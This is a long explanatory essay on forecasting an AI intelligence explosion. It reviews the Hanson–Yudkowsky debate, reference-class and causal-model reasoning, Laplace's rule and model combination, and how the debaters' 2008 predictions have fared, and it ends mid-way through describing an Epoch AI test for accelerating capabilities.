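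Suppose prices rise 2 percent a year and everyone expects this to continue. The central bank then lets inflation rise to 5 percent. Companies earn more for their products while wages lag behind, so companies hire more people. But workers come to expect 5 percent and ask for raises to match. Once wages catch up, companies lose the extra profit that led them to hire, and unemployment returns to its old level while inflation stays at 5 percent.

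In the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. As Yudkowsky tells it, economists had observed the Phillips curve while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank stopped doing so in order to push unemployment lower, employers and workers changed their expectations and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson that anyone predicting the effect of a new policy should model whatever will stay the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This is now known as the Lucas critique.

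Yudkowsky thought Moore's Law was like the Phillips curve. People had observed Moore's Law only while engineers thought at one speed, so it might shift when that speed changed. He wanted a model that would still hold when minds became faster, larger or better designed. He recognized that this conflicts with the lesson of the outside view, which is to rely on measurable quantities and be wary of invented ones. The difficulty of designing the next chip, for example, has no direct measure, unlike the number of transistors on a chip.

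A causal model can also use past cases that seem to conflict. The 2013 report lists many growth records with different shapes. Chess programs gain roughly the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubles, while the number of books written in Europe rose sharply after the invention of printing. Yudkowsky warned against choosing one of these curves as the model for AI, or counting how often each shape occurs. All the records are true, so a good model should be able to explain all of them.

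He suggested treating progress in chess programs as the result of computing power and programmers' accumulated work. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. A forecaster who looked only at hardware would have missed this gain, which came from better software.

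The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust a trend when its causes change, but it doesn't provide a better forecast. A better forecast requires a model of the causes, and that model can also be wrong. Yudkowsky's model depends on how quickly research gets harder, and that rate may also change once machines do the research. He conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error.

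A rough model can help to correct a precise one. Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers let the number of machines grow, but left out the possibility that they would be faster, larger or better designed than human minds. Yudkowsky thought that all three would raise growth and that Hanson's estimates were therefore too low. Hanson replied, in a comment on a draft of the report, that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean considering it negligible, and that modelers nearly always have to leave something out. Yudkowsky agreed but still thought the omissions biased the result in a predictable direction. He may be right about these three factors, but a forecaster would also have to consider omissions that push the other way, such as laws that keep machines out of some jobs.

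### Hanson's rule for new ideas

Hanson's main objection to Yudkowsky's method was that new theories and concepts are far too easy to invent. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, another post in the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argued that people should test them on well-understood cases before using them on unfamiliar ones. Someone with a theory of how Newton and Einstein made their discoveries should check whether it also explains ordinary insights. Someone who thinks a new kind of matter fills the voids in distant space should look for it nearby.

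Hanson thought that his own concepts, which came from growth economics, had passed such tests, whereas Yudkowsky had devised many of his himself. Hanson repeated his advice in a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, and called it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggested looking for examples to which a claim should apply, and comparing the results when two concepts apply to the same cases. A reader replied that approval by a respected field is not enough, since medicine before the twentieth century had such approval and was often wrong. The reader thought experiments and proofs were better tests.

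Yudkowsky asked Hanson which concepts someone could have tested before humans existed and then used to predict human intelligence. Hanson admitted that an observer then might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. His rule may therefore leave people without a suitable concept when something truly new is about to happen. But this doesn't make an untested concept reliable, and Hanson warned against trusting one merely because it would be convenient.

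Yudkowsky's second reply was that several theories can pass the same test. One well-known theory of growth assumes that people make new ideas by combining old ones, for instance three at a time. A hundred ideas can form 161,700 combinations of three, and two hundred can form 1.3 million. There are soon far more combinations than anyone can explore, so progress depends on the number of researchers. The theory may fit the data, but so would any other theory in which ideas outnumber the people exploring them, so the fit is no evidence that new ideas come from combining old ones.

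The record of Moore's Law has the same problem. Time, investment and the amount of thinking engineers had done all increased together, so the past data can't show which of them made chips improve. The answer affects the forecast only if that pattern changes, for example because the engineers think faster.

Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson applied his rule to his own work. Adding machine workers to a simple growth model, as Hanson had done, was a new assumption, and Yudkowsky asked how many he could add before the model counted as untested. Hanson answered that standard models combine how many people work, how long they work and how fast they think into a single number for labor. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many researchers can't do as much as the original researchers given a hundred times as long, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. Hanson agreed that treating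 researchers' speed separately would be reasonable. By then they disagreed mainly about how far to trust a model that included faster minds.

Economists have since done some of the testing Hanson wanted, by comparing research effort with progress in fields with good records. In their growth equation, Yudkowsky's modest claim requires only that λ is above 0, meaning that more research effort brings faster progress. An intelligence explosion requires λ to be larger than β, which measures how quickly research gets harder, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

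### Computers already help to design chips

Another reader of *The Weak Inside View* objected that chip makers needed more computing power to design each new generation of chips. If the extra power only kept the doubling time from growing, faster minds might do no more than that. The reader added that nobody had predicted this rise in difficulty, and that people who planned for progress faster or slower than Moore's Law had failed, as Ted Nelson did with Xanadu, an early hypertext project.

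This is a stronger version of Tim Tyler's point that chip engineers already used computers, but Yudkowsky's distinction between using computers and running on them still applies. If chip speed doubled every 18 months, the engineers' computers became about a hundred million times faster in forty years, while the engineers thought no faster.

The failed projects don't count heavily against Yudkowsky either. Human engineers were still designing the chips, so by his test the planners should have trusted the graph. The reader's remark about difficulty is more worrying, because if a rise in difficulty surprised people before, another could make the speed-up much smaller than expected.

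Yudkowsky also suggested a different cause for Moore's Law, which is that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with the pace the industry expected. If so, the doubling time was partly a business target, and faster engineers might have let Intel meet it more cheaply instead of beating it. But a competitor with equally fast engineers would have had a reason to beat it, and customers who thought a million times faster would be unlikely to want to wait 18 months for their next computer. Yudkowsky thought someone at Intel would know whether the company had worked this way, but he didn't know how to check this from public records.

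### Experiments and factories

Fast thinkers may also have to wait for the physical world. Yudkowsky wrote that this already happens in astronomy and particle physics. Astronomers who thought twice as fast, he wrote, might only become more frustrated by how little telescope time they get. Progress in pure mathematics, by contrast, depends almost entirely on thinking.

Suppose again that minds a million times faster than ours take over chip design. How much faster chips would improve depends on how much of each 18-month doubling is spent running experiments and building factories, which would take as long as before.

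| Share of the 18 months spent on experiments and factories | Time per doubling with the faster minds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 seconds | 1,000,000× |
| 1% | 5.5 days | 100× |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 10× |
| 50% | 9 months | 2× |
| 90% | 16 months | 1.1× |

All the rows show a speed-up, as the weak inside view predicts. But a million-fold gain in thinking speed may shorten the doubling time by only a tenth.

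Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect something better than the bottom rows. Most laboratories close at night so their staff can sleep, which suggests that staff limit the work more than equipment does. Nobody can currently make researchers think faster, so there has been little reason to build much faster instruments. If instruments became the main obstacle, people would spend more on improving them. Better thinkers could also choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from each result.

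He admitted that building new instruments is slower than rewriting software, and that this could prevent a very rapid takeoff. He mainly hoped that an AI might get around the delay by working out how proteins fold by thought alone, then using custom-made proteins to build tiny, fast-working machines. This adds a specific and disputed technology to an argument that was supposed to rest only on the broad effect of faster thinking. A shortage of computing power for experiments may delay AI research in a similar way, even when no factories are involved.

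### Predictions without dates

Another complaint was that a prediction with no date can never be proved wrong. If someone says that people will one day copy their minds into computers, and nobody has done it by 2060, the prediction can still come true later. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a problem but answered that he didn't know when AI would begin to improve itself and couldn't just make up a date.

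He shouldn't, but he could have given a range. Readers pointed out that people have to act on their best guess anyway, and that someone who expects self-improving AI next year should behave very differently from someone who expects it in 2100. One reader proposed that he imagine spreading a million valuable tokens over the next hundred years and collecting only those he had placed on the year when AI reached some milestone. Placing them evenly would show almost complete ignorance, but even that would be useful to know, and later readers could compare it with what happened.

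The claim about faster minds is conditional, so it doesn't need a date in the same way. If people build such minds and progress doesn't speed up, the claim is wrong. But it can't be proven wrong until someone builds them, so it is little help in deciding whom to believe before then.

Yudkowsky's wider theory was easier to refute. In the book that Hanson and Yudkowsky published, he lists three things that should not happen if his analysis is right:

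- An AI that modifies itself by trial and error rises from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that mostly doesn't modify itself past the level of a very smart human, and it continues to improve smoothly without an intelligence explosion.
- Many specialized AIs, none of them more capable than any one human, trade knowledge and skills and speed up the whole economy together.

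The third was his best guess at what Hanson expected, and he warned that he might have misunderstood Hanson. None of the three has a date, but each could prove him wrong. They depend on much more than the effect of faster thinking, so one of them could happen without refuting the weak inside view.

### No record of past clashes

Yudkowsky wondered how often extrapolating a trend and modeling its causes had each been right when the two gave opposite predictions. In 2008 he couldn't think of a single historical case of such a conflict, though he said he might not know enough history.

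One of his partial examples was the financial crisis caused by house prices falling after a long rise. Some people foresaw the crisis well enough to profit from it. Another example was the first molecules that could copy themselves. He thought that nobody could have predicted their effects from the lifeless universe before them without modeling how copying works, but he did not claim that he would have managed this himself.

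The Phillips curve, which he brought up five years later, is a better case. In the late 1960s, before the evidence was in, the economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps correctly warned that the trade-off would not last because people's expectations would change. But this is only one case, and people remember it because the trend failed. A fair record would also include all the times when someone had a plausible reason to expect a trend to break and it continued.

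Without such a record, nobody can say how reliable the weak inside view is. Yudkowsky takes a reasonable precaution by insisting on lopsided support, but people are often sure that all the good reasons are on their side.

### From a speed-up to a foom

Yudkowsky's method gives good support for some speed-up once much faster minds do the research, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain. In the growth equation, a million-fold increase in research effort makes progress a million times faster if λ is 1, a thousand times faster if λ is 0.5 and only four times faster if λ is 0.1. These are the initial gains, before research gets any harder.

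Yudkowsky said he could not calculate the course of a takeoff because it would involve sudden insights, bottlenecks and lucky finds, and because a process that feeds back into itself would magnify even small irregularities. "So I stick to qualitative predictions," he wrote, and he summed up his own as "AI go FOOM". But a foom is both fast and local, so the prediction includes claims about duration and about who holds the gains. In an earlier post he had predicted a jump within weeks or hours.

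Hanson mocked this kind of reasoning by imagining a company that wants a million dollars from investors. The company studies many models of demand for its product, and in nearly all of them demand grows either very slowly or very fast. Investors would earn billions in the fast ones, so the company argues that even a 0.1 percent chance of fast growth makes the investment worthwhile. Hanson answered that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many such models one can think of. Yudkowsky replied that he expected most AIs not to take off either. If an AI's improvements are too small, its feedback loop can stay stuck for a billion years. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open how likely any AI is to avoid getting stuck and how fast it would then improve.

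By 2013 Yudkowsky had become more cautious about predicting how long takeoff would last. He wrote that going from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds. This range is much closer to what a weak inside view can support.

The example of the fast engineers assumes that someone has already built them, so it is no evidence about when that will happen. Hanson noticed this and, in his comment on the post, asked Yudkowsky for the analysis that made him expect hand-coded AI within a few decades and expect it to be a single machine suddenly able to take over the world.

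The example also gives no evidence about how many projects would have such minds. Yudkowsky had separate reasons to expect a single winner, but Hanson had reasons against it. The support for a local takeoff was therefore not lopsided, so by Yudkowsky's second condition the weak inside view could not settle the question.

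## What reference classes can and cannot exclude

The weak inside view could not show that a foom will happen. Some people have claimed that the outside view can show that it won't. To rule out an event this way, a forecaster needs:

- a reference class that both sides accept
- enough past cases to push the probability below whatever level counts as negligible
- a process that still works the same way in the new case, at least in the respects that affect the result.

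Hanson's UberTool story meets all of these requirements. The world has had many thousands of companies, people did the thinking in all of them, and none is known to have suddenly taken over most industries by improving its own tools. An investor can safely ignore UberTool's plan. But if an AI does the thinking instead, the process may differ, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much that would matter. So reference classes can't rule out a foom, although they can rule out some stories about how one would start.

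### One event, many classes

Every event belongs to many classes, and the same outcome can be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference-class problem. The logician John Venn discussed it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach took it up in the twentieth century.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives an example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid. The crowd includes 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99 percent if we compare him with everyone at the rodeo, 10 percent with scouts, and 33 percent with Canadians.

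Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This excludes the class of everyone at the rodeo, but it doesn't decide between the scouts and the Canadians, because neither is a subset of the other. The class of Canadian scouts is narrower than both, but Alfred is its only member, so it is too small to give reliable statistics.

We can work out from the numbers in this example that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make 11 people if the groups didn't overlap, but only 10 people paid. Someone must therefore be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. We couldn't work this out from one class alone.

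Usually there is no such shortcut. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, so treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't avoid it. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees, and adds that the real difficulty is working out which objective facts should constrain those beliefs. Hájek also describes a circularity in his *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023). The right class for estimating how long he will live seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, but it is unclear which evidence is relevant unless one already has some probabilities. Takeoff forecasts have the same problem. To decide whether past innovations are comparable, we need to know how much it matters that a machine does the research, which is a large part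 of what we wanted to learn from the class.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose two models of hospital patients are equally accurate overall but disagree about a group of 1,000 patients. One gives each of them a 20 percent chance of returning within 12 weeks, and the other gives 40 percent. When the hospital counts how many return, at least one model will turn out to be wrong about the group. The hospital would learn very little about which model was better from a single patient, and a takeoff is also a single case.

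### The exchange of 2010

The LessWrong user taw put the intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which taw gave a success rate of 0 percent. In the same post, taw also dismissed cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Taw compared it with everything else that had ever promised eternal or very long life. Readers instead compared it with treatments that reverse what people once considered death, such as resuscitation and heart transplants. Cryonics fits both classes, and the second contains several successes.

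One reader sensibly suggested limiting the reference class to predictions that had detailed arguments behind them, because people use the outside view to correct detailed arguments that overlook ways to fail. That would exclude most religious prophecies but keep forecasts of distant technologies. Another reader wanted someone to collect such forecasts and count how many came true. If a person gives cryonics a 5 percent chance, the record counts against that estimate only if clearly fewer than 5 percent of similar forecasts came true. Taw called the success rate tiny but did not provide a count.

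Yudkowsky replied in February 2010 with *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He used "conversation halter" to mean an argument that people should stop looking for further arguments. He accepted that stopping is sometimes right, such as when repeated experiments have settled a question. To see what the research on planning had settled, he wrote out the evidence without the labels "inside view" and "outside view".

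Suppose a student planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. If many other students have similar records, we can reasonably predict that she will finish about one day early and ignore her reasons for expecting better. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

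He then did the same for AI. The evidence was Hanson's list of four growth modes, with their dates and doubling times. Yudkowsky found the argument from this list interesting but didn't accept it. He objected mainly to the further claim that people should adopt Hanson's estimate and disregard arguments about how self-improving AI would work. That claim was based on studies of students' homework, and Yudkowsky was right that it doesn't follow from them.

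He also complained that people can find a matching class after any outcome. If AI takes off fast in one place, they can say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up together, they can say it resembled the start of farming, and if nothing happens, they can say the prediction resembled the failed prophecies.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people and had never tried to end the discussion. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't, but still objected to the June 2008 post in which Hanson told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next jump as an exception. Another commenter defended Hanson, pointing out that a person can expect an argument to be weak and still be willing to hear it.

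Hanson thought the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was the record of earlier meetings between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't extend the trend of such meetings becoming more peaceful as technology improves, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. He suspected that people choose whichever reference class supports the conclusion they already hold. This suspicion is reasonable, and it applies equally to his own comparison of AI with the origin of life.

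### How much a record of zeros can show

Suppose both sides did agree on a class, and that nothing like a foom had ever happened in it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such records in the eighteenth century. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1/(*n* + 2).

Laplace assumed that, before anyone sees the record, every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* misses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. The average chance of *n* + 1 misses in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the chance that *n* misses are followed by another. The chance that they are followed by a hit is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

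| Past cases, none with the event | Chance in the next case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 98 | 1% |
| 998 | 0.1% |

Hanson's preferred curve contains three earlier speed-ups. None was over within months, so none was a foom, but three cases still leave a 20 percent chance that the next one will be. Lowering that chance to 1 percent would take 98 cases without a foom. Failed prophecies of the end of the world could supply that many, but only if the sects that believed them are comparable to groups of AI researchers.

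The 20 percent is not evidence for a foom either, because it depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption, which gives 50 percent before any cases are counted. Another common assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent, leads to 12.5 percent after three cases. With so few cases, the result depends too much on the assumption to rule anything out.

The estimate also depends on when the record begins. By the same rule, after *n* years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). AI research is about 70 years old, so the chance of a foom in the next ten years would be 10/81, or about 12 percent. If we count from the beginnings of farming, roughly 10,000 years ago, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. The shorter record seems fairer, because nobody could have built an AI in the Bronze Age. But someone could argue that nobody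 had a realistic chance of automating AI research until about five years ago, and the formula would then give more than 60 percent.

### Mixing a class with a causal model

A forecaster who doesn't fully trust either method can mix them. Suppose someone puts 90 percent of their trust in a class that gives a foom a 1 percent chance, and 10 percent in a causal model that gives it a 50 percent chance. The combined forecast is

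0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

The causal model contributes 5 of these 5.9 percentage points, even though it gets only a tenth of the trust. Even if the reference class implied a chance of zero, the answer would still be 5 percent, so adding another thousand failed prophecies to the class would barely change it. Only changing the model's forecast or the trust placed in it would change the answer much.

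| Trust in the causal model | Result if the model says 10% | If it says 50% | If it says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 25.5% | 45.5% |

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had similarly noticed that inside views tend to produce more forceful claims, so they dominate when people take both views at face value. The commenter concluded that "use the outside view" really means "don't trust yourself to use the inside view".

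This kind of mixing is easy to abuse. A prophet certain that the world will end next year can ask whether you are more than 90 percent sure that he is wrong. If you give him 10 percent of your trust, his prophecy gets a chance of at least 10 percent. But if 20 prophets name 20 different years and you treat each of them this way, the chances add up to at least 200 percent, which is impossible because the world can end only once. Our trust in all the rival models can total only 100 percent, and we would have to divide it between Yudkowsky's model and causal models in which research gets too hard or experiments take too long. If we split the 10 percent given to his model equally between it and one that puts the chance of a foom at 1 percent, the combined chance of a foom falls from 5.9 to about 3.5 percent.

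A skeptic can also abuse the method by giving a model 0.1 percent of their trust without examining it. The chance of a foom then comes out at 1.05 percent, regardless of the argument's quality.

The best protection against both abuses is to adjust trust in the class and the causal model as results come in. Economists face the same problem with competing models of the economy, and *Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, a Federal Reserve post, recommends judging the models by comparing their predictions with what happened. A prophet loses all trust by this test if his predicted date passes without the event. Suppose we also use the class and the causal model to forecast something we can observe soon. If the class gave the actual result a 50 percent chance and the model gave it 10 percent, trust in the model should fall from 10 percent to about 2 percent, which lowers the chance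 of a foom from 5.9 to 2.1 percent. If the model gave the result 50 percent and the class gave it 10, trust in the model should rise to 36 percent and the chance of a foom to 18.5 percent.

### Starting odds and the burden of proof

Even when the outside view can't rule out an event, it can provide a starting probability. A starting probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if a foom is coming as if it isn't would change the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9 percent. Raising the chance to 50 percent would take evidence that is 99 times as likely. The lower the starting probability, the heavier the burden of proof on someone who predicts a foom. But someone who starts from Laplace's 20 percent has odds of 1 to 4, and the same tenfold evidence raises the chance to 71 percent.

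The commenters in 2010 argued over who should carry this burden of proof. One thought it fell on anyone who proposes to ignore evidence, since a perfect reasoner would use all of it. Hanson replied that a perfect reasoner has no use for burdens of proof either. He said that people tend to rely too much on inside evidence, and that warning them about this requires singling out one kind of evidence. The commenter accepted this but doubted that studies of optimism about schoolwork justified discounting inside evidence much outside ordinary planning. That doubt seems fair, because someone who predicts a foom may be afraid of it and isn't estimating when they will finish their own task.

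Another commenter brought up better evidence for Hanson's warning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts on politics and foreign affairs generally forecast worse than simple statistical models, and that experts who relied on a single grand theory did particularly badly. Yudkowsky answered that foreign-affairs experts have dreadful incentives, and that he would be very suspicious if anyone had built the statistical models after the events. But political upheavals resemble a takeoff much more than homework does. Tetlock's results are a good reason to distrust both a confident prediction of a foom from one theory of intelligence and a confident prediction of no foom from one theory of growth.

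In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), Stuart Armstrong argues that the outside view is most reliable about human bias, because people have similar biases in every era. For most of history doctors were educated and respected but useless, so education and respect alone are poor reasons to believe a forecaster. He finds Hanson's growth modes much less convincing, because he thinks brains, farming and industry each have their own explanation. He thinks newly discovered documents about the Industrial Revolution would not change anyone's view of farming or of future technology.

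A reader of Armstrong's post replied that a large enough discovery might well do so, and that several transitions might have a common cause, such as a change in how innovations spread. If so, the growth modes would be a better reference class than Armstrong allows, and it would be worth asking whether AI changes how innovations spread in the same way.

### Several classes and a causal model together

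The charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) uses the term "sequence thinking" for breaking a decision into questions, making a best guess at each one and accepting whatever follows. Arguments for a foom often have this form, and they can be weaker than they feel. If an argument has five independent steps, each 80 percent likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 33 percent. GiveWell contrasts sequence thinking with "cluster thinking", which relies on more than one model.

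In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Muehlhauser recommends something similar for difficult forecasts. The forecaster first combines several outside views, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjusts the result if they know something about the causes. For example, someone predicting how much they will enjoy a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food. If they then eat a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, they should lower their estimate. Muehlhauser also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

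Yudkowsky's example from technology is the speed of a single processor, which rose for decades, through several kinds of hardware, until the trend broke down in 2004. An outside view suggested that it would keep rising. But an engineer who knew that the energy needed for each calculation was not falling fast enough could have expected trouble from heat around 2005. This was one of the very few cases Yudkowsky had found in which a trend and a causal model clashed, and the causal model was right.

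A researcher working for Muehlhauser searched the chip industry's official forecasts to see whether anyone had predicted the breakdown in advance. He found accurate warnings that leaking current might stop progress between about 2003 and 2005, but nobody who had predicted that it would. The forecasts published from 2001 to 2005 still listed speeds that turned out to be far too high, though the industry described them as targets. The engineers understood the causes well but could not tell whether someone would find a way around the problem. People understand the causes of an intelligence explosion much less well, so a causal model of one should usually adjust the forecast from past cases rather than replace it.

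Muehlhauser distinguishes combining models from averaging them. The 5.9 percent figure came from averaging, which assumes that either the reference class or the causal model is correct but leaves open which one. Combining allows the truth to be a blend of the two, and it gave better predictions than averaging in a 2011 study of machine-learning methods that Muehlhauser cites. For a takeoff, a blend might be a world in which one company pulls far ahead in AI research while thousands of others share the profits from using its AI. Averaging Hanson's forecast with Yudkowsky's leaves out this possibility. However, machine-learning researchers have plenty of data from which to learn how to blend their models, whereas takeoff forecasters have to rely on judgment.

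Some of the apparent conflict between models disappears when each is used only for the questions it covers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *making decisions using multiple worldviews* observed that most models make strong predictions about a few things and hardly any about the rest, so on most questions only one model is much help. For example, Hanson's growth data don't show who would hold the gains, so on that question they don't conflict with Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a single winner.

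## How the predictions have fared since 2008

No AI has gone through a foom, so Hanson and Yudkowsky's main disagreement remains open. But both also predicted how AI would develop before that point, and many of those smaller predictions have since come true or failed. There is also now some evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### Scoring the debate

About fifteen years after the debate began, a LessWrong user searched the debaters' book of roughly 700 pages for predictions that events had since tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the resulting post, covers the 2008 exchange, the Jane Street debate and what both men added up to 2013. The reviewer hoped that using a single document would avoid picking only one man's best or worst predictions. The reviewer worded each prediction so that Yudkowsky would accept it and Hanson would reject it, then asked whose followers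 would have been less surprised by what happened. Five of the predictions seemed fairly easy to judge.

| Prediction | What the reviewer thought had happened | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, is not a promising route to AI | Language models do nearly everything better and need none of Cyc's knowledge | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before emulations | AI has advanced a long way, while emulations look as distant as in 2008 | Yudkowsky, slightly |
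| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Developers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another system | Hanson |
| An improvement to one AI will do little for others | A better version of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, also helps with speech and images | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Most progress has needed far more computing | Hanson |

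The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

That lead depends on how one counts. The predictions about exchanging knowledge and sharing improvements are nearly the same, as the reviewer noticed, and merging them ties the score at two each. Hanson also considered emulations only slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first, so being wrong about that counts little against him. He was more clearly wrong about Cyc, and by 2011 he conceded that it might have too little information or store it in the wrong format.

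The prediction about how much computing power AI needs matters most for a takeoff. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps one from 1996. If he was right, a few people in a basement could go from a weak AI to an overwhelming one just by finding better algorithms. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

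This is largely what happened. The reviewer dates the modern era to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing used in training runs doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase.

Yudkowsky later attributed the need for so much computing to the researchers' limited intelligence, not to a basic fact about computer science. He may be right that a cleverer designer would need far less, but nobody can check this until someone finds a more efficient method. Even if he is right, a hidden project in a basement would still need as much computing, because its human members would have the same limits. But an AI doing the research might find much more efficient methods that people have missed.

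Algorithms have also mattered. One commenter described models with about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that matched older models ten times their size with a tenth of the training computation. The commenter thought this should count as a win for Yudkowsky. It at least shows that software gains that take little computation are possible once a company has enough chips to find them.

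### Where readers disagreed

Readers objected most to the reviewer's judgment that Hanson had been more accurate than Yudkowsky about AI systems exchanging knowledge. The reviewer's best example was that people can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their parameters. Two commenters thought Yudkowsky had been more accurate. One said that language models can learn from each other's output but can't usefully exchange their internal representations. The other noted how often developers throw away an old model and train a new one from scratch.

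The commenters seem right that one model can't read another's internal concepts, but Hanson was closer on the consequence he cared about, which was whether rivals could catch up with a leader. They can do so by training on the leader's output or copying its methods.

One of these commenters suggested a simpler score, with Yudkowsky clearly ahead on how soon AI would come and how general its designs would be, and Hanson clearly ahead on the importance of computing, massive investment, and large projects that sell their products to the world. The commenter wanted to postpone judgment on most other questions because Yudkowsky expects things to change a great deal once an intelligence explosion begins. This roughly even score seems easier to defend because each item covers a broad and obvious feature of the AI industry.

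The reviewer didn't award a firm point on the value of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did not need it, but DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and StarCraft is more like the real world than Go is because players can't see everything. Language models depend even more on human writing. Google's PaLM 2 Technical Report lists 18 people for work on the training data, more than it lists for the architecture.

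Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how many insights were needed to get from the AI of their day to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said about ten, with perhaps only one or two of them important, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, later described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, and the reviewer thought most recent progress also consisted of many small improvements. But if "few insights" means that a simple design can do a great deal, Yudkowsky's prediction has fared better.

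### Beyond Yudkowsky's side

Yudkowsky thinks the evidence strongly favors him. In a later conversation with Richard Ngo, he recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a brain region for car design. He had argued that complex architectures would generalize across many subjects, and then GPT-3 generalized more with a simpler one. He concluded that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis".

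The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky did predict in the book that an AI able to do one human job well would be able to learn many others. That implies that advanced AI will be broad, but not that a simple network will become broad just because people make it larger.

Yudkowsky was right in the disagreement about breadth but partly wrong about what would produce it. He expected it to come mostly from deep insights, but developers achieved much of it by using more data and computing power with a simple design. They also did so before AI was doing much of the research.

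This sequence has mixed implications for a foom. Scaling took years, cost a great deal of money and happened at several companies at once, so the world had more warning than Yudkowsky's basement project would have given. But any self-improvement that follows will start with an AI that already knows much of what people have written. Yudkowsky said that one outcome that would refute him is people pushing an AI past the level of a very smart human without an explosion. Years of smooth progress from scaling are a step towards that outcome, but the test applies only once an AI is well past that level at research in general.

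Hanson has changed his views less, although he acknowledged in 2022 how much simple architectures could do. At the time of the review, he put the chance of AI doom below 1 percent, while Yudkowsky put it above 99 percent. Readers pointed out that some of that gap comes from different definitions of "doom".

### What the score shows about the two methods

The reviewer also concluded that Hanson had been right to rely on concepts that had already made successful predictions. Hanson used economic theory and the history of other technologies to predict that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread. Yudkowsky used his comparison of human and chimpanzee brains to argue that algorithms mattered more than computing power.

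The predictions don't divide so neatly between the two methods. When Yudkowsky argued that AIs wouldn't share knowledge, he relied partly on what he saw at AI conferences in 2008, where every project had a different architecture. He told Hanson that anyone who expected this to change had to make the case. He was extrapolating from a present pattern, with little attention to why it existed. Hanson supplied the cause, that engineers try many designs while a technology is young and then settle on what works.

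Hanson was mistaken in his hopes for Cyc and for emulations, but those hopes were judgments about particular technologies and did not follow from past growth rates.

The outside view therefore did well where one would expect it to, because many technologies have started with incompatible designs and converged, and human engineers developed AI in this period as they had developed cars. This success is a good reason to use past technologies to forecast how an industry run by people will develop. It is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does the research, since people did nearly all the research during the years the reviewer examined.

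### Epoch's test for acceleration

If AI is starting to speed up research, progress should be getting faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for this acceleration using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on the WeirdML programming test. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The analysis used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means steady exponential growth.

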